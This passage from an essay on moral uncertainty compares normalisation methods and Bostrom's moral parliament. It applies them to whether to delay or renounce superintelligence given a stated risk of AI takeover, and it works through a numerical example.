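Another approach puts the theories on a common scale without regard to what they value. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses variance voting, which gives every theory the same spread of values across the options. A simpler method sets each theory's best future at 1 and its worst at 0. In the 80-year example, the restrained future then scores 0.5 for someone who counts only existing people and 0.01 for a total utilitarian. With 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, the combined score is 0.451 and p* is about 0.55, so renouncing is better at a 70 per cent risk of takeover. No theory can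 win merely because it counts more lives. The drawback is that a theory on which almost nothing is at stake gets as much influence as one on which billions of galaxies are.

Bostrom suggests that concern for existing people could be one caucus in a "moral parliament", where each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain, though he would not defend that concern as the whole of ethics. Delegates for living people want medicine soon, while those for future generations want a very low risk of catastrophe, so they could agree to delay superintelligence and spend heavily on treatments for ageing that don't require it. Bostrom's own models support part of this bargain, since people who could expect to live much longer without superintelligence would lose less by waiting for it.
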